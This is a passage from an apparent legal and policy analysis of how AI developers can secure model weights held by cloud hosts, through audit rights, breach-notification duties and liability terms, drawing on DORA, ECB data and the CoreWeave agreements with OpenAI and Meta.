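European banks obtain much more because the law requires them to. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. If a technology supplier's service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the financial company, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and the supplier can't use its own policies or another contract to obstruct them. The supplier must also cooperate in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

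The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, set out its own expectations in July 2025 in its *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (2025). The guide acknowledges that cloud services are hard to monitor and audit. According to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025), banks can't rely solely on certificates or SOC reports, and they can't outsource the verification of compliance. They should also have their own monitoring tools and staff who can interpret the results. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services* (2025) notes that the guide isn't legally binding, but banks that ignore it may have to justify that decision to their supervisor.

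Financial institutions have found these rights hard to use alone. A speaker from Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, recalls in HashiCorp's *Agile with compliance* that when the exchange first told an American cloud company it wanted a full audit, this was "not compatible with their culture". Deutsche Börse also considered itself too small to audit a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft, so it joined other German institutions in auditing the cloud companies. Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks followed.

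The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, founded in 2017, now represents more than 50 institutions, according to AWS. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits* explains that members of a pooled audit agree on the scope, the method and how to share the cost. The group's 2024 audit of AWS ran from February to December, and all the fieldwork took place on site at two locations in Europe and North America. It assessed selected services against the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix. An audit of Google Cloud took about six months and was entirely remote. Christina Hepp, an audit head at Commerzbank, said the auditors verified documents, reviewed samples, interviewed experts and looked into live systems.

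Amazon and Google published these accounts themselves. The accounts include praise from the auditors but no findings, so outsiders can tell that the audits were substantial but not how well either company did.

European supervisors can also inspect some suppliers directly. They have designated 19 technology companies as critical, according to *DORA-update 7* (2026) from the Dutch markets regulator, AFM. The software company Fabasoft names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. Under DORA, a designated company that refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for up to six months, a maximum total of about 0.5% of its annual turnover. Outside the EU, supervisors can inspect a site only if the company consents and the local authority doesn't object.

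An AI developer isn't a bank, so it can't invoke DORA. But it can still cite DORA in negotiations, because a provider that supports critical functions at a European bank should already have accepted the terms DORA requires.

### How often customers use these rights

The most detailed public figures come from the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), which covers 109 large banks. The banks rated 3,507 of their 29,022 contracts for critical functions as non-compliant with European outsourcing guidelines. They had not audited 2,123 of the non-compliant contracts, or about 60%, in the previous three years.

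Many of these contracts don't involve cloud services, and the ECB gave no audit figures for the compliant ones, which may have a much better audit record. But even if the banks had audited every compliant contract, 7% of all their critical contracts would have gone three years without an audit. The ECB also warned that non-compliance could be higher than reported, because the banks assessed themselves. A year later, the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) put non-compliance at 9.9%, about two percentage points lower. It also reported an increase in contracts last audited more than three years earlier, but gave no number.

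A customer that can't leave has less power to insist on an audit. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external providers would be difficult or impossible to move to another provider. The developer in the invented deal would have the same problem. If banks skip audits despite a legal duty to manage these risks, a developer with no such duty could easily do the same, so it should put inspection dates in the contract.

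### The burden on providers and other tenants

Providers object that individual inspections take too much of their time and expose other tenants. If 100 customers each sent inspectors for one week a year, an average of about two teams would be in the building at any time. Inspectors might see other tenants' equipment, read logs that contain their data or learn where the cameras don't reach. A thief could also pose as an inspector. These objections are serious, because giving every customer unrestricted access would make all of them less safe.

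Pooled audits address the complaint about time. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum* reports that a pilot at Google covered the planned scope and cost significantly less than separate audits would have. A group of London banks has completed its first audit of a major cloud company and is planning more, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit*.

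Pooling would suit AI developers less well. They are few and compete with one another, so they may not want to share what worries them. A pooled audit also concentrates on shared controls and visits few sites, so it could miss the hypothetical hall, as a general SOC 2 report could.

A dedicated site resolves the objection about other tenants. If the hypothetical hall holds only the developer's cluster, inspectors there can't see anyone else's machines. They might still pass other tenants in the landlord's lobby, but an escort can supervise them there.

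For shared systems, the provider and developer can use an independent tester who sees everything but tells the developer only about findings that affect its cluster. DORA requires outside testers to carry professional indemnity insurance, which covers losses from their mistakes, and to provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test. The developer should help choose the tester and pay part of the fee, so that the tester doesn't depend entirely on the provider for future work.

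### OpenAI's clause on testing CoreWeave

The public text of the OpenAI agreement does not expressly permit OpenAI to test CoreWeave's systems. Section 4(b) sets out what happens if OpenAI attempts to probe, scan or penetrate them or to breach their authentication, "whether by passive or intrusive techniques". It later refers to "the foregoing right to conduct Customer Security Testing", so a court would probably conclude that OpenAI has such a right.

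OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems is broad. The public text doesn't require OpenAI to give notice or get approval, and it doesn't limit how often OpenAI can test. The definition of CoreWeave's systems includes equipment that its subcontractors use to provide the service, but those subcontractors didn't sign the agreement. A tester who attacks a landlord's door system without the landlord's permission may be committing a crime, even if CoreWeave has agreed to the test.

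OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the test results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information, except that results about parts of the system based on OpenAI's own specifications are confidential to both companies. OpenAI may use confidential information to exercise its rights under the agreement, so it could probably use test results to show that CoreWeave had breached the security standards. It couldn't publish the results or warn another customer about the same weakness. CoreWeave has a good reason for this restriction, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. But the restriction also means other customers may never hear of a serious flaw unless CoreWeave tells them.

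OpenAI also bears much of the cost of accidents. An interruption caused by a test doesn't count as downtime. On the same terms, a test that stopped the invented cluster for four hours would waste about $274,000 of rent, and the developer couldn't count those hours towards any credit for poor service. OpenAI must also take reasonable precautions to prevent its tests from causing a security incident.

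Another clause may narrow the right considerably by barring OpenAI from decompiling or reverse-engineering any part of CoreWeave's systems outside agreed development work. Testers often need to reverse-engineer firmware to find hidden flaws, so CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI may scan the management network's firmware but not study how it works. CoreWeave's acceptable use policy could also restrict testing. It is an unpublished exhibit, and exhibits generally override the contract's main text.

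The public text also sets no deadline for CoreWeave to fix the problems OpenAI finds, and CoreWeave could charge for any fix that goes beyond the industry norm.

Neither CoreWeave agreement expressly grants a right to audit on site in its published main text, although the unpublished exhibits might. OpenAI can ask for information about the security standards CoreWeave uses, which is a narrower right than being able to ask for evidence that CoreWeave follows them. OpenAI and CoreWeave apparently expected some visits, because their definition of confidential information includes what one party learns "through inspection or observation". The main text of CoreWeave's agreement with Meta has no equivalent testing clause. Meta needs written approval before using the service in a way that compromises the service's integrity, which would include many intrusive tests.

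### Terms that decide whether a right works

A right to audit "if the customer reasonably suspects a breach" is weak, because the developer may need the audit to find evidence for its suspicion. The developer should be able to make routine inspections without giving a reason, and a warning sign such as a missing drive should trigger an extra one. A return visit to check repairs shouldn't count toward the yearly limit on inspections. DORA requires financial companies to decide in advance, according to risk, how often they will inspect and what they will look at, and a developer can do the same.

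Providers reasonably want to keep competitors from auditing them, but an unlimited veto over the auditor lets them stall the audit. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing on a list of approved audit firms when they sign the contract. DORA requires financial companies to check that auditors have the right skills when a service is technically complex. An audit of the invented hall would need expertise in server firmware as well as the ability to review badge logs.

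Inspectors should be able to talk to night-shift technicians without a manager in the room, because compliance staff may know the policy better than they know what happens on shift. Inspectors also need copies of records, with other customers' details blacked out, so that they can compare one month's badge list with the next.

The confidentiality clause should let the developer show the findings to everyone who needs to act on them. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta allows each side to share confidential information with auditors and advisers, while its agreement with OpenAI lists agents and consultants. Neither list includes insurers, who may want to see the findings before agreeing to cover a theft.

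Inspections are cheap compared with the rent. Four inspectors for five days at $3,000 a day each would cost $60,000, or 0.01% of the developer's yearly rent. But if the contract lets the provider bill for its own staff at any rate, the provider can make audits expensive enough to discourage the developer from requesting them. According to Jones Day, the ECB guide recommends a clause on how to calculate audit costs and another on remediation. A good remediation clause sets deadlines for repairs and lets the inspectors check the work.

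The inspection right must also cover the landlord's building. Outsourcing contracts at large euro-area banks have four subcontractors on average, according to the ECB, and a promise from the provider doesn't oblige any of them to admit inspectors. The landlord needs to agree in writing to admit them, and the provider needs a flow-down clause in its contracts with its other subcontractors.

Some suppliers may say that the law forbids them to grant access. *DORA 134*, a question submitted to the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, claims that Finnish law prevents telecom operators from giving customers the access DORA calls for. EIOPA rejected the question, so its page doesn't settle whether the claim is correct. The developer should find out about such obstacles before signing.

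### An audit right for the invented deal

The developer might propose the following terms, with invented figures:

1. The developer may inspect the hall twice a year with ten working days' notice and four times a year with two hours' notice. It may also inspect within 48 hours if a drive is missing, a log stops or someone enters without approval.
2. It may send its own staff or any of five firms named in the contract. The provider may reject an individual only for failing an agreed background check.
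3. Inspectors may enter every room from which someone could reach the cluster, including the landlord's rooms. They may interview staff privately and copy the relevant records.
4. The provider sends the developer a live copy of the door log and the management network log.
5. Once a year, an independent firm may try to break in through the doors, the management network and the staff. The provider and landlord sign its permission letter in advance, and all three agree which systems are off limits.
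6. Both sides keep the findings confidential but may show them to their auditors, lawyers, insurers, regulators and the courts.
7. Each side pays its own costs, but the provider pays for any inspection that finds a serious breach.
8. The provider repairs serious weaknesses within 7 days and others within 30, and the inspectors check the repairs.
9. If the provider or landlord blocks an inspection, the developer pays 10% of each month's rent into a neutral account until the inspectors finish. After 30 days, it may remove its weights and stop paying rent, and after 60 days it may terminate.

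The last term has to override any ban on withholding payment, like the one in both CoreWeave agreements.

### A provider that delays

Suppose the contract instead says only that the developer may audit "on reasonable notice at a mutually agreed time". The developer asks for an inspection. The provider replies that its engineers are busy with an upgrade. A month later it objects to the audit firm, then says that the landlord has its own approval process. After 90 days, the developer has paid about $150 million in rent and nobody has entered the hall. The developer could argue that the provider acted unreasonably, but each excuse sounds plausible and the contract sets no deadline for granting access.

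The proposed terms remove most of these excuses because the notice fixes the date, the contract names the audit firms, and the landlord has already agreed to admit them. The provider could still have a real emergency, such as a fire, so the developer should allow one postponement of up to five working days.

If the provider refuses, the neutral account puts only slight pressure on it. The developer would withhold $5 million in the first month. If the provider borrows at 10% a year, going without that money for 30 days would cost it about $41,000, which a provider with something to hide would gladly pay. If the developer stopped paying rent entirely after 30 days, the provider would lose more than $1.6 million a day. But that threat is credible only if the developer has somewhere else to run its model, so it should arrange reserve capacity before it needs to use the clause.

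A more careful provider would let the inspectors in and then delay them, for example by assigning one escort to four people and keeping the records manager unavailable. The two sides would then disagree about whether the inspection had finished. The contract should list what the inspectors must see and name an outside expert to decide any dispute within five days.

Even a short delay gives the provider time to make changes. For example, it could remove former employees from the badge list, which would make the hall safer but hide how long they had been able to get in. The live copy of the door log would still show any entries they had made.

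## Setting breach-notification duties

In the invented deal, inspectors see the hall for only a few days a year, and the live logs record only what door readers and servers detect. For everything else, the developer depends on the provider to tell it when something goes wrong. The notice clause specifies which events the provider must report, how quickly and in how much detail.

### What counts as an incident

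The OpenAI agreement requires CoreWeave to report a "Security Incident", which includes any loss of OpenAI's confidential information or disclosure of it to an unauthorized party. Unauthorized access to a subcontractor's facility associated with that information also counts, and OpenAI doesn't have to show that the intruder touched its data.

But the wording about facilities applies only to subcontractors. If an intruder entered a hall that CoreWeave owns and nobody could show that he reached OpenAI's data, the event would apparently fall outside the definition. An intrusion at a leased hall might also fall outside it, unless the landlord counts as a subcontractor.

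The definition also excludes some losses that result from a breach of the agreement by "such Party", which probably means the owner of the information. If so, CoreWeave might not have to report a leak that began with OpenAI's mistake. A developer should delete this exception, because it needs to know about a theft no matter who was at fault.

Meta's definition covers unauthorized "use" as well as access, so it could apply to a technician who had permission to handle a drive but not to copy it. CoreWeave also has to report broken safeguards to Meta, but apparently only if they amount to a breach or incident under privacy and security laws. Many of those laws protect personal data, so a forced lock on a rack that stores model weights might not qualify.

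Neither definition expressly includes suspected access. A provider that finds an unexplained login on its management network could spend three weeks investigating before concluding that an intruder read anything. It may never reach that conclusion, because reading a server's memory may leave no record of what was read. The developer should therefore require notice when the provider "knows or reasonably suspects" that an incident has happened.

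The contract should also cover failed break-ins. CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would monitor its systems for suspicious activity, including attempted break-ins, but the public text of the contract doesn't require it to report attempts that fail. An attacker who fails once may try another method, such as bribing a technician. Providers can reasonably object that systems on the internet receive thousands of failed logins a day, and that reporting them all would make the important ones hard to spot. The clause can therefore be limited to attempts that target the developer's cluster, use a real employee's credentials or involve someone physically at the site.

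The landlord is the party most easily left out of breach-notification duties. A guard who finds a forced door tells the landlord, which may not know whose machines are inside. The developer should define an incident to include any intrusion into the building or its door, camera, power and cooling systems, whoever runs them. The provider then needs the landlord to promise to report the same incidents, so that it can notify the developer.

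### Whose knowledge starts the clock

CoreWeave's deadline for notifying OpenAI starts when CoreWeave becomes aware of the incident, and its deadline for notifying Meta starts at "discovery". Neither agreement's public text specifies whose knowledge counts as CoreWeave's.

New York law generally treats what employees learn at work as known to their employer, with an exception for an employee who has wholly abandoned the employer's interests. A bribed technician's knowledge that he copied a drive might therefore not start the notification period. What a landlord's guard knows might not start it either, since he doesn't work for the provider. However, CoreWeave is liable for its subcontractors' inaction as if it were its own, so if a subcontractor kept quiet about a breach, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave had failed to report it.

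The developer can avoid this dispute by listing in the contract the people whose knowledge counts as the provider's, including contractors, the landlord and the landlord's guards. It can also have the notification period start when an automatic alert goes off, which gives the provider a reason to have someone watch the alerts at night.

### How long the clock runs

CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of a breach "without undue delay" and within a time limit that CoreWeave redacted. OpenAI must tell CoreWeave within 72 hours about an incident that affects CoreWeave's systems or confidential information. CoreWeave must notify Meta "immediately", and no later than a redacted limit or the deadline in privacy law, whichever is shorter. For comparison, CoreWeave has 24 hours to tell OpenAI that a natural disaster or similar event has stopped it from performing the contract.

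Notification deadlines also add up as a report passes from one company to the next. If the landlord in the invented deal has 72 hours to tell the provider, and the provider has another 72 to tell the developer, the developer may not learn of a forced door until six days after a guard finds it. If each had four hours, the developer would know within eight.

Delivery can add another day, because under both agreements a notice that CoreWeave emails counts as received 24 hours after it is sent, even if no one has opened it. Meta's notices to CoreWeave count as received only after 72 hours. An intruder who can read the developer's email would also learn from the notice that the provider had detected the intrusion. The developer should require a phone call to a number that someone answers at all hours, followed by a written notice through a separate channel.

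### Notice contents and forensic access

CoreWeave's notices to Meta and OpenAI have to describe the incident, CoreWeave's response and what the customer should do. Meta's agreement also requires a list of affected resources, and it lets CoreWeave send what it knows at first and add the rest later. Allowing later updates is sensible because a provider that has to explain everything at once will wait until it can. Under the OpenAI agreement, a notice doesn't count as an admission of fault unless CoreWeave expressly admits fault, so CoreWeave's lawyers have less reason to hold the notice back.

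For a suspected theft of weights, the developer should ask for more detail:

- Which machines, drives and accounts did the intruder reach?
- When did the earliest suspicious event happen?
- How much data left, and where did it go?
- Could the intruder still have access?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its reporting form in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The form covers whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework. A contract could use the same terms so the developer could compare the incident with known attacks.

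The developer also needs evidence it can examine for itself. CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would cooperate fully and preserve all related records and evidence. But CoreWeave is primarily responsible for investigating its own systems, and the public text doesn't expressly let OpenAI send investigators or copy a server's firmware. Meta is entitled to "any and all information" about an incident, although CoreWeave could argue that this means only what Meta needs to comply with privacy law. The public text of the Meta agreement doesn't expressly require CoreWeave to preserve evidence.

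Lawyers may also restrict what the provider shares. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to assess incidents as part of a "privileged internal investigation", which can keep the investigators' report confidential. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the developer should ask for the original logs, drives and firmware images instead of relying on a right to the report.

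American defense contracts require a contractor that reports a cyber incident to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Defense Department can request them, and to give the department access to equipment for forensic analysis if asked. The developer in the invented deal could require the same, and forbid the provider to restart, wipe or return a suspect machine until investigators have copied what they need. A restart can erase malicious software that exists only in memory. The developer should keep paying rent on any machine it asks the provider to hold, or the provider will have a reason to rush the investigation.

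### Who may speak publicly

CoreWeave generally needs Meta's written approval before it makes any statement about an incident to a third party, including the media, vendors and regulators. If the law requires a statement without Meta's approval, CoreWeave must promptly give Meta a copy unless the law forbids sharing it. A separate clause bars CoreWeave from confirming or commenting on information about Meta.

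A customer has good reason to want this control, because an early announcement could warn the thief or attract others to a weakness the provider hasn't fixed. But Meta's restriction on telling vendors could delay the response. Read literally, it would require CoreWeave to get Meta's approval before telling a landlord that someone had broken into the landlord's door system. The developer in the invented deal should let the provider share technical facts with the landlord, equipment suppliers and other tenants, as long as the provider doesn't identify the developer or its model.

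The public text of the OpenAI agreement has no clause specifically about statements about incidents. Its confidentiality and publicity terms would stop CoreWeave from revealing OpenAI's secrets or using its name in a press release without approval. CoreWeave could probably still announce that it had suffered an incident.

Mondaq notes that publicly traded companies have four days to disclose a material incident to the US securities regulator. These are business days, counted from when the company decides that the incident is material. CoreWeave is publicly traded, so a large theft from a customer could force it to file publicly while the customer was still investigating. The developer should ask to see any such filing in advance, where the law allows.

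### Legal reporting deadlines

Laws and government programmes set their own deadlines. Most require a report to a government, not to the customer whose weights are missing.

| Rule | Deadline | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds | Does theft of weights without personal data trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 72 hours to the regulator; the host tells the developer without undue delay | In force, with changes under negotiation | The developer if it decides how to use personal data; the host if it processes that data for the developer | No |
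| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | In force through national laws | Cloud hosts and data center operators; some developers | Probably, if the incident is significant |
| FedRAMP | As short as 15 minutes for some incidents | New rules issued in 2026 | The certified host | Only if the incident affects the certified service |
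| US defense contracts | 72 hours from discovery | In force | The contractor and relevant subcontractors, which could include either company | Only if it involves covered defense information or systems |
| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure law | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Reporting rule not yet in force | Probably the host, and possibly the developer | Probably, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial |
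| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force | The developer | Only if the theft results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The developer | Only if the theft results in death or injury |

The GDPR answer is less certain if the model has memorised personal data. European data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. The developer should therefore assess whether someone could extract personal data from the stolen weights before deciding it has nothing to report.

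The GDPR deadline may also change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that EU member states want to extend it to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. In October 2026 this was only a negotiating position. Talks with the European Parliament would begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

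NIS2 addresses the developer's concerns better because it applies even when no personal data is involved. Its detailed rules for data center operators treat compromised physical access as a significant incident, which could require a landlord to report a break-in even if nobody can show that a file is missing. However, the report goes to national authorities, and the duty to tell customers is narrower.

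CIRCIA could eventually have a similar effect in the United States. CISA proposed the reporting rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists information technology among the 16 sectors covered and gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. But a contract signed now shouldn't rely on the rule, because the White House was still reviewing it on November 11 and its final terms and start date were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

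The two state laws on advanced AI cover the theft of model weights only when it leads to physical harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that under the RAISE Act, a theft becomes a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 has much the same test. A developer could therefore have its best model stolen and, under that test, not have to report it to either state until someone was hurt.

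New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A host that doesn't tell the developer about an incident could therefore delay the report to the state. The reports are also exempt from New York's public records law, so other developers that use the same host might not learn about the incident from them.

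The developer therefore can't rely on these laws for prompt notice that someone has stolen its weights. It has to get that promise from the provider.

### Copying time and detection time

The time needed to copy a file is

time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second.

Transferring the 1-terabyte file in the invented deal takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The formula also gives the speed a thief would need to finish within a given notice period.

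| Notice period | Speed needed to copy 1 terabyte in that time |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8.9 gigabits per second |
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits per second |
| 24 hours | 93 megabits per second |
| 72 hours | 31 megabits per second |
| 15 days | 6.2 megabits per second |

At about 31 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in 72 hours. A notice sent 72 hours after the copying started would usually arrive too late to stop it, even if the provider noticed the copying immediately. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief could have copied the file 324 times by then. Limiting the speed of outgoing connections would give the developer more time to respond.

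Detecting an intrusion often takes much longer than copying model weights. The security company Mandiant reported a median of 11 days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery in the cases it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 26 days when an outsider other than the attacker reported it. Ransomware shortens the overall median because the attackers announce themselves to demand payment, which someone quietly stealing model weights has no reason to do.

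In 2025, Mandiant and Google described a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against law firms, technology companies and others in which intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many victims no longer had the logs that would have shown how the intruders got in. The average comes from selected investigations, so it can't be applied to AI data centers in general, but it is a good reason to keep logs for at least two years.

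A shorter notice period reduces only the delay after someone detects the intrusion. If detection takes 26 days, cutting the notice period from 72 hours to one hour reduces the total delay from 29 days to just over 26. The developer would then gain more from monitoring its own copy of the logs than from negotiating faster notice.

### Notice terms for the invented deal

The developer could set different deadlines according to how serious the event is. The figures below are invented.

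| Event | Notice to the developer |
|---|---|
| Suspected copying of weights, an unexplained large transfer or a missing drive | Phone call within 15 minutes, written notice within 1 hour |
| Unauthorized entry to the hall, the management network or the landlord's security systems | Phone call within 1 hour, written notice within 4 hours |
| A failed attempt that targets the cluster or uses a real employee's credentials | Written notice within 24 hours |
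| Other failed attempts | Monthly totals |

The notification deadlines should start when anyone on the agreed list, including the landlord's guards, first suspects an event. After a serious event, the provider should send updates every four hours until both sides agree that the immediate danger is over.

Such short deadlines will produce false alarms, as the provider may warn. If the developer received ten a year and shut down the cluster for two hours each time, it would waste about $1.4 million of rent. With a 1% annual chance that a file worth $1 billion is stolen, the expected loss is $10 million a year, so the warnings would be worth their cost if they prevented about one theft in seven. The developer could reduce that cost by shutting down only the machines that hold weights.

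### What notice can still achieve

Once a thief has a complete copy of a model, a breach notice can't get it back, but it can help the developer protect the next version. The developer can close the route the thief used, replace passwords and keys, and move unfinished models to another site. It can also warn the authorities, look for the stolen model on public hosting services, and prepare for attackers who use the weights to find ways around the model's safeguards. Investigators are more likely to identify the thief if they reach the logs and machines before routine maintenance erases the evidence.

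Earlier warning can prevent the theft itself, because a thief often must enter the building or network before reaching the file. In October 2026, criminals attacked the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks AI's research machines and reached those machines a day later. A 72-hour notice would have arrived about two days too late. If the provider had detected the attack at once and called within four hours, Fireworks would have had most of a day to disconnect the machines and move its data.

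## Liability caps, indemnities and insurance

Once someone has copied the weights, the developer's main remaining remedy under the contract is money. The developer must prove that the provider breached a duty and that the breach led to the theft, and it must claim a type of loss that the contract allows it to recover. A liability cap limits the award, and the provider must be able to pay it.

### How a claim would run

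A door log that shows one person at a rack can prove a breach of the two-person rule, but it is harder to prove that the breach led to the theft if the developer also keeps copies of the weights elsewhere. In a New York civil court, the developer must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If three sites are equally likely sources, each has only a 33% chance of being the source, so the developer would lose against all three providers. The developer could make different tiny, harmless changes to the weights at each site so that it could trace a stolen copy to its source, but this helps only if someone recovers the copy.

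The developer's own conduct could also reduce its award. CoreWeave is responsible only "to the extent" that a breach on its side caused an incident, so it would argue for a smaller award if the thief had also used a stolen OpenAI password.

New York courts separate direct losses, which follow naturally from the breach, from consequential losses, which arise through the customer's other dealings. Profits the developer would have earned by selling access to its model are normally consequential, and most hosting contracts exclude them. The loss from stolen weights is hard to classify. The developer still has its own copy, so the provider could argue that the only loss is future profit.

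The $1 billion production cost may also be the wrong measure of damages. In *E.J. Brooks v. Cambridge Security Seals*, a 2018 trade-secret case, New York's highest court refused to let a manufacturer recover the development costs a rival had avoided by copying its process. The court reasoned that compensation should reflect the claimant's losses, which may differ from the copier's savings.

The developer can reduce both risks by agreeing on a value in advance. The contract could treat the theft of weights as a direct loss equal to their documented production cost, less one twenty-fourth of that cost for each month since training ended. A theft after six months would count as a $750 million loss. As with the credit for missing drives, the figure has to be a reasonable estimate. The calculations below use the full $1 billion.

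### Standard and negotiated terms

In its standard customer agreement, AWS (2026) limits its liability for a service to what the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months. A customer that spent $600 million a year on a service would have a $600 million cap after the first year. AWS also excludes liability for "the value of your content", so the main part of a claim for stolen weights would fail regardless of the cap. For customers in the European Union, neither the cap nor the exclusions protect AWS from liability for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

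CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) set a similar 12-month cap and exclude all liability for customer data. NVIDIA likewise accepts no liability for what users upload to its cloud service. CoreWeave's terms for its ARENA trial service exclude even direct damages, which is another reason to test with a dummy file.

These terms make sense for a customer who signs up online and pays $500 a month, because the provider can't tell whether a file is worth $10 or $1 billion. A provider that builds a dedicated cluster for an AI developer knows roughly what the cluster will hold, and large customers negotiate different terms.

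| Terms | Cap | Excluded losses | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | 12 months' payments | Value of content, lost profits, indirect losses | Gross negligence and wilful misconduct, for EU customers |
| CoreWeave, standard | 12 months' payments | Indirect losses, and apparently anything concerning customer data | Only what the law requires |
| CoreWeave, trial | Nothing payable | Direct and indirect losses | Only what the law requires |
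| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Redacted, with a separate security cap | Lost revenues, indirect losses | Confidentiality breaches, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Redacted, with a separate privacy and security cap | Lost profits, goodwill, the cost of a replacement service, indirect losses | Confidentiality breaches, but not security breaches |

The redactions hide whether the security caps are higher than the general ones, although a higher limit is the usual reason for having a separate cap. OpenAI's cap is also an aggregate, so multiple claims would draw on the same sum. If the invented deal had a $900 million aggregate cap and the developer recovered $300 million for one incident, the developer could recover at most $600 million more over the rest of the five years.

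### Security breach or confidentiality breach

How much OpenAI recovers for a theft could depend on how the breach behind it is classified. If the theft results only from a breach of the security standards, the security cap applies and OpenAI can't claim lost revenues or consequential losses. If it results from a breach of confidentiality, neither limit applies. Under the same terms, the claim in the invented deal would be at most $900 million for a breach of the security standards alone, but $6 billion for a breach of confidentiality, made up of the $1 billion production cost and $5 billion in lost profit.

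OpenAI has a good argument for the second label. Besides barring disclosure, the confidentiality section requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's confidential information from "access by any third party", with at least the care it gives its own most important secrets. Another clause refers to disclosure of OpenAI's data caused by a breach of that section, so the parties evidently expected confidentiality to cover files on the machines.

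CoreWeave could reply that nearly every theft would then count as a confidentiality breach, leaving the security cap with almost no purpose. Courts try to give every clause some effect, and they often prefer a specific clause to a general one. OpenAI could answer that the cap would still cover attacks that destroy data or stop the service without exposing a secret. Both readings are plausible, and a developer shouldn't leave a $5 billion difference for a judge to decide.

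CoreWeave's agreement with Meta favours CoreWeave by providing that a breach of the privacy or security sections "shall not constitute" a breach of confidentiality, for which liability is uncapped. Meta could still claim without a cap if, for example, a CoreWeave employee deliberately gave Meta's business plans to a rival. But if weights were stolen from a badly guarded rack, CoreWeave would have a strong argument that the security cap applies. Under the public text, Meta cannot recover lost profits even for a confidentiality breach, though a redacted sentence in the same clause may change that.

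The OpenAI agreement also lists losses that count as "direct damages" regardless of how a court would otherwise classify them. They include fines owed to American government agencies, the cost of notifying people, and up to a year of credit monitoring. These mostly concern personal data, and a theft of weights might cause none of them. The list also includes damages from the disclosure of OpenAI's data, but only to the extent that a breach of the confidentiality section caused the disclosure. The agreement already lifts the exclusion of indirect losses for such a breach, so listing these damages mainly avoids a dispute over whether they are direct. The list does not help OpenAI recover the value of the weights if only the security standards were breached.

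The agreed value in the invented deal should therefore apply to any breach of the security exhibit, although the cap would still limit it.

### What an indemnity covers

Contracts often include an indemnity for security incidents, but it usually covers only claims brought by third parties. Suppose the thief in the invented deal takes files belonging to the developer's customers along with the weights. If the customers sue the developer for $40 million, the provider may have to pay the legal fees and the settlement. The indemnity doesn't cover the developer's own loss of $6 billion, because that loss isn't a third party's claim.

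CoreWeave's indemnity for OpenAI is broad within that limit. It covers third-party claims over CoreWeave's negligence, its breaches of confidentiality, and incidents caused by its breach of the security standards. If both companies' security failures caused an incident, CoreWeave pays only its share. CoreWeave also controls the defence, so its lawyers could decide how to argue a case about OpenAI's secrets. CoreWeave's indemnity for Meta is much narrower than its promises to OpenAI and Microsoft. It covers only claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property or contractual rights.

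Some indemnities protect the provider instead of the customer. Under CoreWeave's standard terms, the customer must cover claims that result from the customer's data. If a criminal used stolen weights to attack a hospital and the hospital sued CoreWeave, CoreWeave could try to make the customer pay, even though CoreWeave had failed to protect the weights. The public version of the OpenAI agreement leaves out which claims OpenAI must cover. A developer should exclude from its indemnity any claim that follows from a theft at the provider's site.

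The developer needs a separate promise of reimbursement for its own losses. That promise should mention legal fees, because New York courts generally make each side pay its own lawyers in a contract dispute unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

### How claimants try to get past a cap

A customer whose contract has a low liability cap will look for a claim that the cap doesn't cover, often gross negligence. New York courts reserve that term for conduct that shows reckless disregard for others' rights or comes close to intentional wrongdoing.

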